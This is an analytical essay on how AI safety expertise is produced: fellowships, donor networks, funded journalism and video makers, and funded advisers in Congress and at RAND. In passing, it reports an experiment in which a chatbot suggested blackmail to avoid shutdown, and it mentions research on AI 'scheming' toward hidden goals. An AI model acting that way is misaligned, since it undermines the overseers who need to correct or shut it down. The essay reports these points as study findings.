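In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues use an imaginary undergraduate to show how someone enters the field. The student joins a group because of an interest in the ethics of computing, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the debates on web forums and decides on a career in reducing AI risk. Later, while building language models at a technology company, the student realises that one community has influenced all these decisions and is increasingly shaping how everyone else thinks about AI.

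Much of the recruiting happens through introductory courses. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki summary of other people's surveys, reports that 37 per cent of the people who took BlueDot's course in 2022 work full-time in AI safety. That is a high rate for an introductory course, but people who sign up for one often already want such a job, so the figure doesn't show how many careers the course changed.

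The next step is a paid research fellowship. The largest is MATS, the mentoring programme that began with five fellows, and GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) runs a similar scheme for people who study policy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and compares the programme's admission rate to Harvard's. According to the wiki, moving one person into the field costs $5,000 to $40,000, depending on how much supervision a programme gives.

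These programmes are large relative to the field. The wiki cites a 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, communications and other work. A single MATS group of 100 equals a sixth of the technical researchers, so the people who choose its fellows have real influence over who becomes an expert in the field. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field. It therefore picks people who stay, but the figure doesn't measure how much the fellowship contributes to that outcome.

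A fellow who doesn't want to work at an AI company will probably look for a job at a nonprofit such as Apollo Research or Redwood Research. Transformer reports that federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so these nonprofits rely on donors with strong ties to effective altruism, many of whom also fund the training programmes. People move between organisations in this field. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has hired from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI and later took a senior safety post in the US government.

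Recognition doesn't always follow funding, though. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis posted on LessWrong, finds that interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The $1 million looks far too low, since Coefficient alone spent $157 million on technical safety research in 2025 and companies pay many interpretability researchers directly. Even so, the mismatch counts somewhat against the idea that attention simply follows grants. The same analysis finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so newcomers can now work for some employers that the donors do not fund.

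### Publishing among friends

A young researcher needs readers, and for years most of the people willing to read alignment work were outside universities. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as a new field with regular workshops at the big machine learning conferences but no conference of its own. So people posted their work on LessWrong and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

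To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators warn that doing alignment research for a living is not enough. Membership is hard to get and depends on what people write rather than who employs them, but existing members judge the writing.

Researchers say they avoid the usual publishing venues because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likens to three years in a slower field. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia, he heard other reasons: they were too busy, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who share their work only with colleagues may never learn what an outsider would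 have noticed. Specialists in language processing complain, for example, that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie coded the papers alone. The test is also harsh, because a paper announcing a new result can hardly cite a replication of it. Navaie's pilot study included no papers from the rest of machine learning, which might do just as badly.

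Ordinary peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Overworked reviewers now give papers to ChatGPT so often that one major conference has publicly condemned the practice, and almost everyone in the field posts papers online before any referee has seen them. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that anonymous account is typical of frontier labs, they make their alarmed employees quieter.

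### Ahmed's four mechanisms

Ahmed and her co-authors studied how the AI safety community grows and sustains itself. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, and examined four kinds of activity: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Each can give a newcomer standing. Forums supply an audience, and career advisers point people towards particular jobs. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on advances in AI, which turns a worry into a number others can quote. Papers recast the community's moral concerns as technical problems, and prizes pay people to work on questions the community has chosen.

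According to the study, these activities reinforce one another and tie the community's moral convictions to its claims to knowledge. Members have also spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so the authors expect the community to keep being heard in the global debate despite its critics.

Ahmed and her co-authors call this group an "epistemic community", by which they mean only that its members share values and methods of producing knowledge. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) uses the older definition from political science, which requires recognised competence and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. A group could meet Ahmed's definition while knowing very little, so the label does not show whether these people are experts in Goldman's objective sense.

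The study is good evidence that a route to recognised expertise exists, and that forums, funders and employers along it share a set of ideas. It is weaker evidence about the effect of money. Ahmed and her colleagues say that the FTX Future Fund's grants in 2022 helped to push the ideas into the mainstream, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, and a qualitative study can't separate the effects of the grants from those of ChatGPT. They also chose to describe AI safety alone, so the study can't show whether AI ethics, or even an unrelated field such as marine biology, would look much different under the same treatment. Ahmed described the work in a talk at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, alongside a companion project on what alignment researchers do at work. She and her colleagues wrote that the community's claims were gaining influence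 and that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic had turned to it for solutions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes a little further, crediting them with describing a culture that "drives" much of today's research and policymaking.

### How separate are safety and ethics?

The computer scientists Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller have since made the kind of comparison that Ahmed's study lacks, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the set.

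Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that link two people from the same camp. It was 83.1 per cent, compared with around half if the labels were assigned at random. The few links between the camps depend on a very small number of people and papers. 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of these links, and when they removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7 per cent.

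Some of this separation comes from the study's method. Authors are labelled by the topics of their papers and linked through those same papers, so two people who write a safety paper together become more alike on the map. The study's statistical test, which shuffles the labels at random, does not remove that effect. Its table also shows that 51 per cent of the repeat authors had matched keywords from both fields, which is hard to reconcile with two closed groups. And "safety" here is a much broader category than the funded network, since it includes mainstream work on making models robust and secure.

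The omissions could matter more. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, partly because they aren't peer reviewed, so they may have missed the people critics have in mind. In the work they did count, about 68 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations stay inside ethics, compared with about 74 per cent for safety. If insularity were a sign that donors had manufactured a field, AI ethics would be nearly as suspect as AI safety.

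### When a network looks like a discipline

A legislator's aide checking someone who has offered to testify might find that the candidate held a competitive fellowship, works at a research institute, has papers that other researchers cite, and appears in newspapers. In an established discipline such as epidemiology, these would be four fairly independent endorsements, because the people behind them have different funders and some would like to prove the candidate wrong.

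In a field of 1,100 people, the fellowship and the institute may have the same main donor, who may also fund the reporter's salary. The candidate's former mentor and current colleagues may have written most of the papers that cite the candidate. Nobody has deceived the aide, but the aide has counted four endorsements where there may be only one or two. Someone whose authority began inside one community, like that of the theologians in Turner's typology, can therefore appear to have the broad public acceptance that physicists have.

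People inside the field worry about this too. Transformer quotes researchers who study "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. They warn that a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the papers that report it, and that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They compare the danger to the 1970s, when scientists convinced themselves that apes had learned language. They want better experiments because they take scheming seriously.

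The closeness also has innocent causes. For nearly a decade hardly anyone else wanted to do this work, and it is quicker to hire someone a colleague knows than to vet a stranger. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, so the insularity article is some evidence that donors tolerate criticism. However, the article criticises the field's habits but doesn't challenge the field's central fear.

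### Paying the reporters

Transformer belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that also trains reporters and pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a grant database page, records nearly $26 million in donations to the centre, 89 per cent of it from Coefficient. Tarbell fellows spend three months in training and nine at an outlet. The centre's *Fellowship* page lists pay of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The cohort grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and hosts have included *Time*, Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News.

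The arrangement became a public dispute in late 2025, when a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also a Tarbell donor. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. On Manifund's figures, the institute has given Tarbell $150,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, so its money is unlikely to have shaped the story. The story should still have disclosed the link from the start.

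Tarbell has several safeguards. It asks newsrooms to disclose the money and names every donor who gives more than $10,000. The host's editors interview fellows before the placement and supervise them during it. People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company confirmed to Tani that their own editors are in charge. Cillian Crosson, who runs the centre, says Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it.

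Critics reply that Tarbell doesn't need to direct anyone. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of the centre's separate grants for individual stories, argues that whoever decides which pitches get money already holds editorial power. Downes, who writes about media and learning, makes the same point about choosing fellows. They are right that no firewall can protect against influence through selection. Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but the two sides disagree about what counts as understanding AI.

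The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include chatbots that encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted models and the energy that data centres use. Most of these are concerns of AI ethics or general technology reporting and have little to do with extinction. The newspaper also didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who write plenty of negative stories without Tarbell's help, so its review doesn't show whether the choice of fellows affected the coverage.

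Hobbhahn says that Tarbell's reporters have read the paper before they call, ask harder questions than their senior colleagues and make fewer mistakes. If so, the training works. But he wrote this to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell. He is also a source for these reporters and runs a safety institute whose work they cover.

Tarbell's grants are growing quickly. In October 2026 it promised $10 million for newsrooms by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). It is giving $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR video podcast, and $250,000 to an NPR desk that covers power and influence. Its grants over the previous four years totalled only about $400,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). At the Dossier's average of $7,600 a story, that would have paid for around 50 articles,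 far too few to explain why the press is gloomy about AI. The new fund is 25 times as large, and a newsroom that relies on it for a whole desk has more to lose than a freelancer with one grant.

Other organisations use the same method to promote different views. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) announced up to $25,000 each for nine journalists and criticised technology companies for pushing "extinction narratives".

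### Paying the video makers

Since at least 2025, safety groups have also recruited people who already have large audiences online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen video makers, some of whom had covered romance novels or climate change. They had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, though they could cover jobs rather than catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them.

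Money can amplify a group's message, though published figures on this are rare. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Without the payment, very few of those viewers would have heard from ControlAI.

Money doesn't explain every popular video. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. The budget and footage were the same, so the difference came from what people like to click on.

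Paid creators do not always adopt the sponsor's view. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Still, campaigns like these can produce recognised experts as well as audiences. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, spoke to the Frame fellows about explaining the risk to ordinary people. He has appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in a documentary trailer with 5.8 million views. Viewers who know him from these appearances have seen that he is persuasive without seeing his research.

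### Tests that donors do not control

Defenders say a young field has to do all this, because nobody can become an expert in a subject that has no teachers, jobs or journals, and somebody has to pay for the first ones. Universities were sceptical and government agencies were not interested, so philanthropists paid. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines the work as "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" an intellectual community. Critics object to the shaping. Medical schools also shape their students, but patients trust doctors largely because an examining board that doesn't depend on the school's donors tests them before they practise. So it matters at which points someone outside the donors' control can reject a would-be AI risk expert.

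| Step | Who decides | What the person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Student group or course | Organisers, often with donor money | Mainly interest |
| Research fellowship | Programme staff and mentors | Research promise |
| Post at an institute | An employer that donors fund | Usefulness to the institute |
| Forum standing | Existing members | Good arguments, by the members' standards |
| Conference paper | Anonymous reviewers from the wider field | Technical soundness |
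| Job at a frontier lab | A company that needs the work done | Technical skill |
| Press comment or testimony | Editors, politicians and their staff | Clarity and relevance |
| Sponsored video | Viewers | Appeal |

The conference paper and the lab job are the strongest outside tests on the list. Reviewers may be careless, but most of them owe nothing to Coefficient Giving, and a company that pays someone to train its models soon finds out whether they can do it. Dated forecasts are another good test, because events show whether they were right, no matter who paid the forecaster. Coxon had passed the lab job test at two companies before the public heard his opinion of superintelligence, though that test measured only his skill at building AI.

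Policy specialists face fewer of these tests. They can publish in academic journals, but they don't produce code that a lab can test, and some go straight from a donor-funded fellowship to advising Congress. Their numbers also seem to be growing faster. EA Crux Project puts annual growth since 2020 at 30 per cent for the field's non-technical staff and 21 per cent for its technical researchers. If those rates continued from the 2025 count, non-technical staff would outnumber technical researchers by about 2028.

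## What did funded advisers do in Congress and at Washington think tanks?

The Horizon fellowship is the best-known donor-funded route to a position in Congress. It places people who work on AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them while they are there. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had also given far larger sums to think tanks that advise Congress. These advisers influenced policy, most clearly in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but they did not get Congress to adopt the licensing requirement for AI developers that their critics feared.

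### The fellows in the Senate

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley were proposing that companies should need a government licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

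Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, according to its grant record, a sum Politico reported as nearly $3 million. That is about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some of their hosts and the cost of running the programme. When Open Philanthropy (2022) advertised for a second group, it named the Defense Department, the Brookings Institution and eight other agencies and think tanks as hosts of the first, but no congressional office. The Senate aides therefore seem to have been funded with later money. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not tell Politico how much that was.

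Open Philanthropy's web page for its Technology Policy Fellowship lists drafting legislation, educating members about technology and preparing for hearings among the duties of fellows in Congress. But Heinrich's spokesperson said that his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said that his fellow had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research, and the committee later hired that person full time. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to minimise what outsiders do for them, but Politico did not identify any bill text that a fellow had written.

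### The critics and the replies

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest or draft legislation that could benefit the funder. He described the fellows as the AI industry's people inside Congress. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not steer anyone towards a particular office. Levine called it "misguided" to think that financial gain motivated the funders.

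Open Philanthropy is a charity with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, not an arm of either company, and Stretton blurred that important difference. But his objection doesn't depend on profit. Open Philanthropy had a policy interest even if it never asked a fellow to support a bill, because it wanted the government to take catastrophic risk seriously and was paying people who would advise the government on that subject.

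David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that Open Philanthropy might be using Horizon to hide where the fellows came from, and he wanted "full disclosure". The programme's early history doesn't fit this suspicion well. Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship under its own name for two years and published the first fellows' names and hosts. Zwetsloot explained the later change of name in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had no charity of his own at first, so Open Philanthropy housed the project until he could set one up and look for other donors.

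Skaggs's demand has since become harder to meet. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures and a fund linked to Open Philanthropy gave 40 per cent of it. Another 59 per cent came through donor-advised funds such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on money for clients whose names don't appear in the filings. Those clients may include Moskovitz and Tuna, so an outsider can't work out how much Horizon still depends on them. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked.

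Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, accused Open Philanthropy of "planting various people in various places". He compared its network to the one Eric Schmidt had built, and worried that lawmakers could not see the interests behind the advice. The matching process partly addresses this concern. According to Zwetsloot, fellows and offices interview each other, either can refuse, and they agree on what the fellow will work on. Horizon also turns down donors who seem to want a specific policy outcome.

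Senate offices pay nothing for donor-funded fellows, so an understaffed office will accept more of them than it would pay for, in whatever subjects donors choose to fund. A donor can therefore change the mix of expertise in Congress without choosing where any fellow works.

### What applicants had to share

Levine and Zwetsloot said that nobody screened applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk. The programme's early documents make this hard to accept in full. In its 2021 call for applications, Open Philanthropy listed three criteria besides seniority, the first of which was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". In the 2022 call, it dropped the word "longtermist" and asked for alignment with its priorities in AI, biosecurity and other global risks. Open Philanthropy also asked applicants to explain how their interests and plans aligned with its goals.

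Politico found another document, which Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, the funder welcomed candidates who shared its concern about "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also praised "ideological diversity" and did not expect anyone "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

Someone could satisfy both halves of that document by thinking catastrophic risk worth studying and then concluding that it is small. But someone who considers the subject a distraction would struggle to describe their plans as aligned with a longtermist funder's, and many such people would not have applied. The document is therefore evidence of selection in the first two groups of fellows. It is weaker evidence about later groups, because Horizon became a separate organisation and its page no longer contains the language. Some fellows have since published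 essays against apocalyptic arguments and burdensome regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The two calls also count against the argument that fellowships supply technical knowledge. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would give "fit" and "soft skills" more weight than knowledge, and that someone with a background in health technology could usually present it as relevant to AI or biosecurity. It offered to teach fellows mostly about how government works, which is reasonable training for a scientist. But a fellow could have reached Washington as an AI specialist without knowing much about AI, and the programme would then have created an expert in the sense that ought to worry people. The programme later set a stricter standard on its web page, asking everyone except junior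 fellows for "demonstrated expertise" in AI, biosecurity or a related field.

### Who may pay a congressional aide?

Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill, which is almost certainly wrong for congressional offices. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, repeated the claim, and so did the Washington Examiner two years later.

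The Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, lets the head of a federal agency borrow staff from universities, certain nonprofits and state or local governments for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The definition of "Federal agency" covers the executive branch, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not mention the offices of senators and representatives, or their committees. The Office of Personnel Management, an executive agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office is not much like the bodies listed.

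The Act does apply in the White House. Jason Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. After he joined the Biden administration in 2021, he used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior colleague from CSET. The Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork and reported on it in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month.

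Buchanan helped design limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. Senator Ted Cruz complained in 2024 that staff hired this way were making policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan answered that he reported only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Fellows in Congress work under each chamber's ethics rules. Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a senator may host fellows if the programme is mainly for their education, and the senator decides whether it is. A fellow whose pay comes primarily from "a single company, individual, or industry" may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* explains that Senate supervisors must also report the amount and source of a fellow's outside pay, and that the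 House has a similar restriction on fellows' work. POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, which draws on a review of hundreds of fellowships, describes outside pay as legal and more common than people might think.

Fellows paid above a certain threshold must also file their own financial disclosures. The Senate Ethics Committee (2021) set that threshold at $132,552 for the year. Horizon's standard package of $105,000, plus $15,000 for health care, was below it.

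It isn't clear that the Senate rule should have kept Horizon fellows from working on AI. Horizon is neither a company nor an industry, so the rule would apply only if Moskovitz counted as the real funder. Even then, "interest" could mean any subject the donor cares about or only a financial stake. The broad reading would stop a cancer charity from paying for a fellow who works on cancer. Under the narrow reading, a billionaire with strong opinions could staff a whole committee as long as he owned no relevant shares. Stretton favours something close to the broad reading, and the senators who hosted the fellows evidently did not.

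### Fellows whom technology companies helped to pay for

Less than two months after the first story, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AI companies were also helping to pay Senate staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has funded fellows in government for 50 years, had just placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. About 35 per cent of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, had proposed the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July and then written to friends who ran the companies. The fellows were at work by October. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took an AAAS fellow, and Horizon contributed $150,000.

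Five of the six fellows had doctorates, which is better evidence of technical knowledge than Open Philanthropy's early calls required. The AI companies provided 35 per cent of the fellows' funding, so they were not the primary funder, and the Senate's restriction does not seem to have applied. AAAS said that the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where fellows worked. Stretton raised the same objection he had made to Horizon, and asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee.

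Two more fellows came through the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, which described one as "presented by" Google and the other as "presented by" Facebook. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, said this was probably legal and almost certainly unethical. Both companies denied influencing the choice of fellows.

TechCongress has gone furthest to keep interested money out. Its founder, Travis Moore, once had to work out a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, and having to ask a big technology company made him "deeply uncomfortable". LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman funded TechCongress' launch, but by 2023 it had operated for two years without corporate money. Moore also considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI, a policy that guards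 against SELECTION by discouraging people who arrive with a cause. The program still accepts people with technical skill. TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a machine learning specialist who went to a Senate committee to work on cybersecurity.

| Fellowship | Source of money, as of late 2023 | Limit on donors' influence | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy at first, then several donors | No money from donors who want specific policies | 15 in the first group |
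| AAAS AI group | AI companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Companies don't choose or place fellows | 6 |
| TechCongress | Foundations such as Knight and Ford | No corporate money | Nearly 100 since 2016 |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | Google and Facebook, one fellow each | Companies say they don't choose or place fellows | 2 in technology |

These programmes exist because Congress has few technical staff of its own, as both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy agree. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had written some 750 reports for committees. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, and that Graves estimates an equivalent would cost nearly $100 million today. Open Philanthropy gave about that much to CSET in CSET's first three years.

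*Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October 2026 that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first. Without outside fellows, many offices would probably ask a company for help, as Moore did, and companies are willing to give it. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Texas to meet executives and lobbyists from firms that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

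Congress accepts fellows because of the shortage, but fellows do little to end it. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that most leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay and just under a third can.

### CSET, CNAS and RAND

The think tanks received much more than the fellows did. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It gave the RAND Corporation, a large, long-established research organisation, $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. It also made several grants to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), including one in 2020 for the researcher Paul Scharre, who later argued for licensing advanced AI.

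Each organisation defended its independence to Politico. CSET said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised AI's present harms. CNAS said it takes no institutional positions on policy. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, cited "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes".

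As with Tarbell's newsroom fellows, such rules can't stop a donor from choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy funded Matheny's centre at Georgetown and then, once he was running RAND, gave RAND money to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, the record of the $5.5 million grant, says Open Philanthropy had "been impressed with Matheny's past work". Matheny, whom Politico called a luminary among effective altruists, already thought AI might be dangerous. Letting him decide how to spend the money was a sensible way to support good research if his judgement was sound, and also an effective way to support his views.

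Grants to RAND continued after Politico's story. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records $10.5 million in October 2023, part of it for a new centre on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* lists $2.5 million, its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* another $2.5 million. These grants and the first $5.5 million total $27 million. The total would be $37 million if the biosecurity money Politico reported was a separate grant, as its different date and purpose suggest.

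On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed AI licensing plan to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder established. The plan aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday said Alstott wanted it private because it was unfinished.

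Private drafts are normal in Washington, but this one weakens RAND's defence. RAND's independence rules apply to its own analysis, and Alstott was promoting a plan that had not been through that process. The timing counts against PURCHASE. He had written the plan and taken it around Congress by the middle of the month in which Open Philanthropy made its first grant of the year to RAND, so the money had little time to change his mind. The later grants did help to amplify him. Alstott was directing RAND's centre for technology and security policy when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that September, and the $6 million appears to have gone to that centre. Mitt Romney said the testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

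### RAND and Biden's executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to share training information and safety test results with the government. In December, Politico reported that Alstott and others at RAND had supplied substantial drafts, especially for this section. In remarks quoted by Liberty Nation, an unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and was running an "influence operation".

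RAND's explanations don't contradict the story. A spokesperson said its staff had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. But in a staff meeting that October, Matheny had said that RAND's analyses had informed a major executive action due the following week. Someone who drafts the first version of a rule usually has more influence over it than someone who comments later, so this is the best evidence that funded advisers changed government policy.

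Cruz wrote in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that the order contained all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony. The overlap suggests that RAND influenced the order, but the testimony came only six weeks before it, when White House staff must already have been well into drafting. They may have shared RAND's ideas or taken them from the same drafts. Other parts of the letter are less careful. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies, and much of the letter concerns an alleged plan to censor Americans.

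RAND also met resistance in Congress. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency assigned to write AI safety standards under Biden's order, about a planned AI research grant to RAND. Politico had reported two months earlier that the committee employed a Horizon fellow. Having a funded adviser on staff evidently did not lead the committee to support funded research.

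Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. RAND's influence had depended on an administration that wanted its help, and much of the policy ended when that administration left office.

### What happened to licensing

Several people whom Open Philanthropy had funded supported licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, Scharre advocated it, and Alstott had a plan for it. Blumenthal and Hawley, a Democrat and a Republican, included it in their framework. If a well-placed network could push a law through Congress, it should have been able to pass this one.

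Congress did not pass it, but catastrophic risk remained on the agenda. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the year's main federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing frontier models. In September, House members from both parties were still asking their leaders to act on "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026).

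The advisers could bring ideas to the right people, but they could not deliver the votes to pass them. A bill's failure in Congress doesn't prove that the advisers lacked influence, since most bills fail and the industry lobbies hard.

### Horizon since 2023

Horizon has grown despite the criticism. It spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit. According to Grantable's summary of its 2024 filing, it spent $5.2 million and had about $20 million in assets, enough for nearly four years at that rate. Its 2025 group of 27 fellows was its largest yet, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Cohort Size*. In its review of that year, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*, Horizon claims that its programmes have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy.

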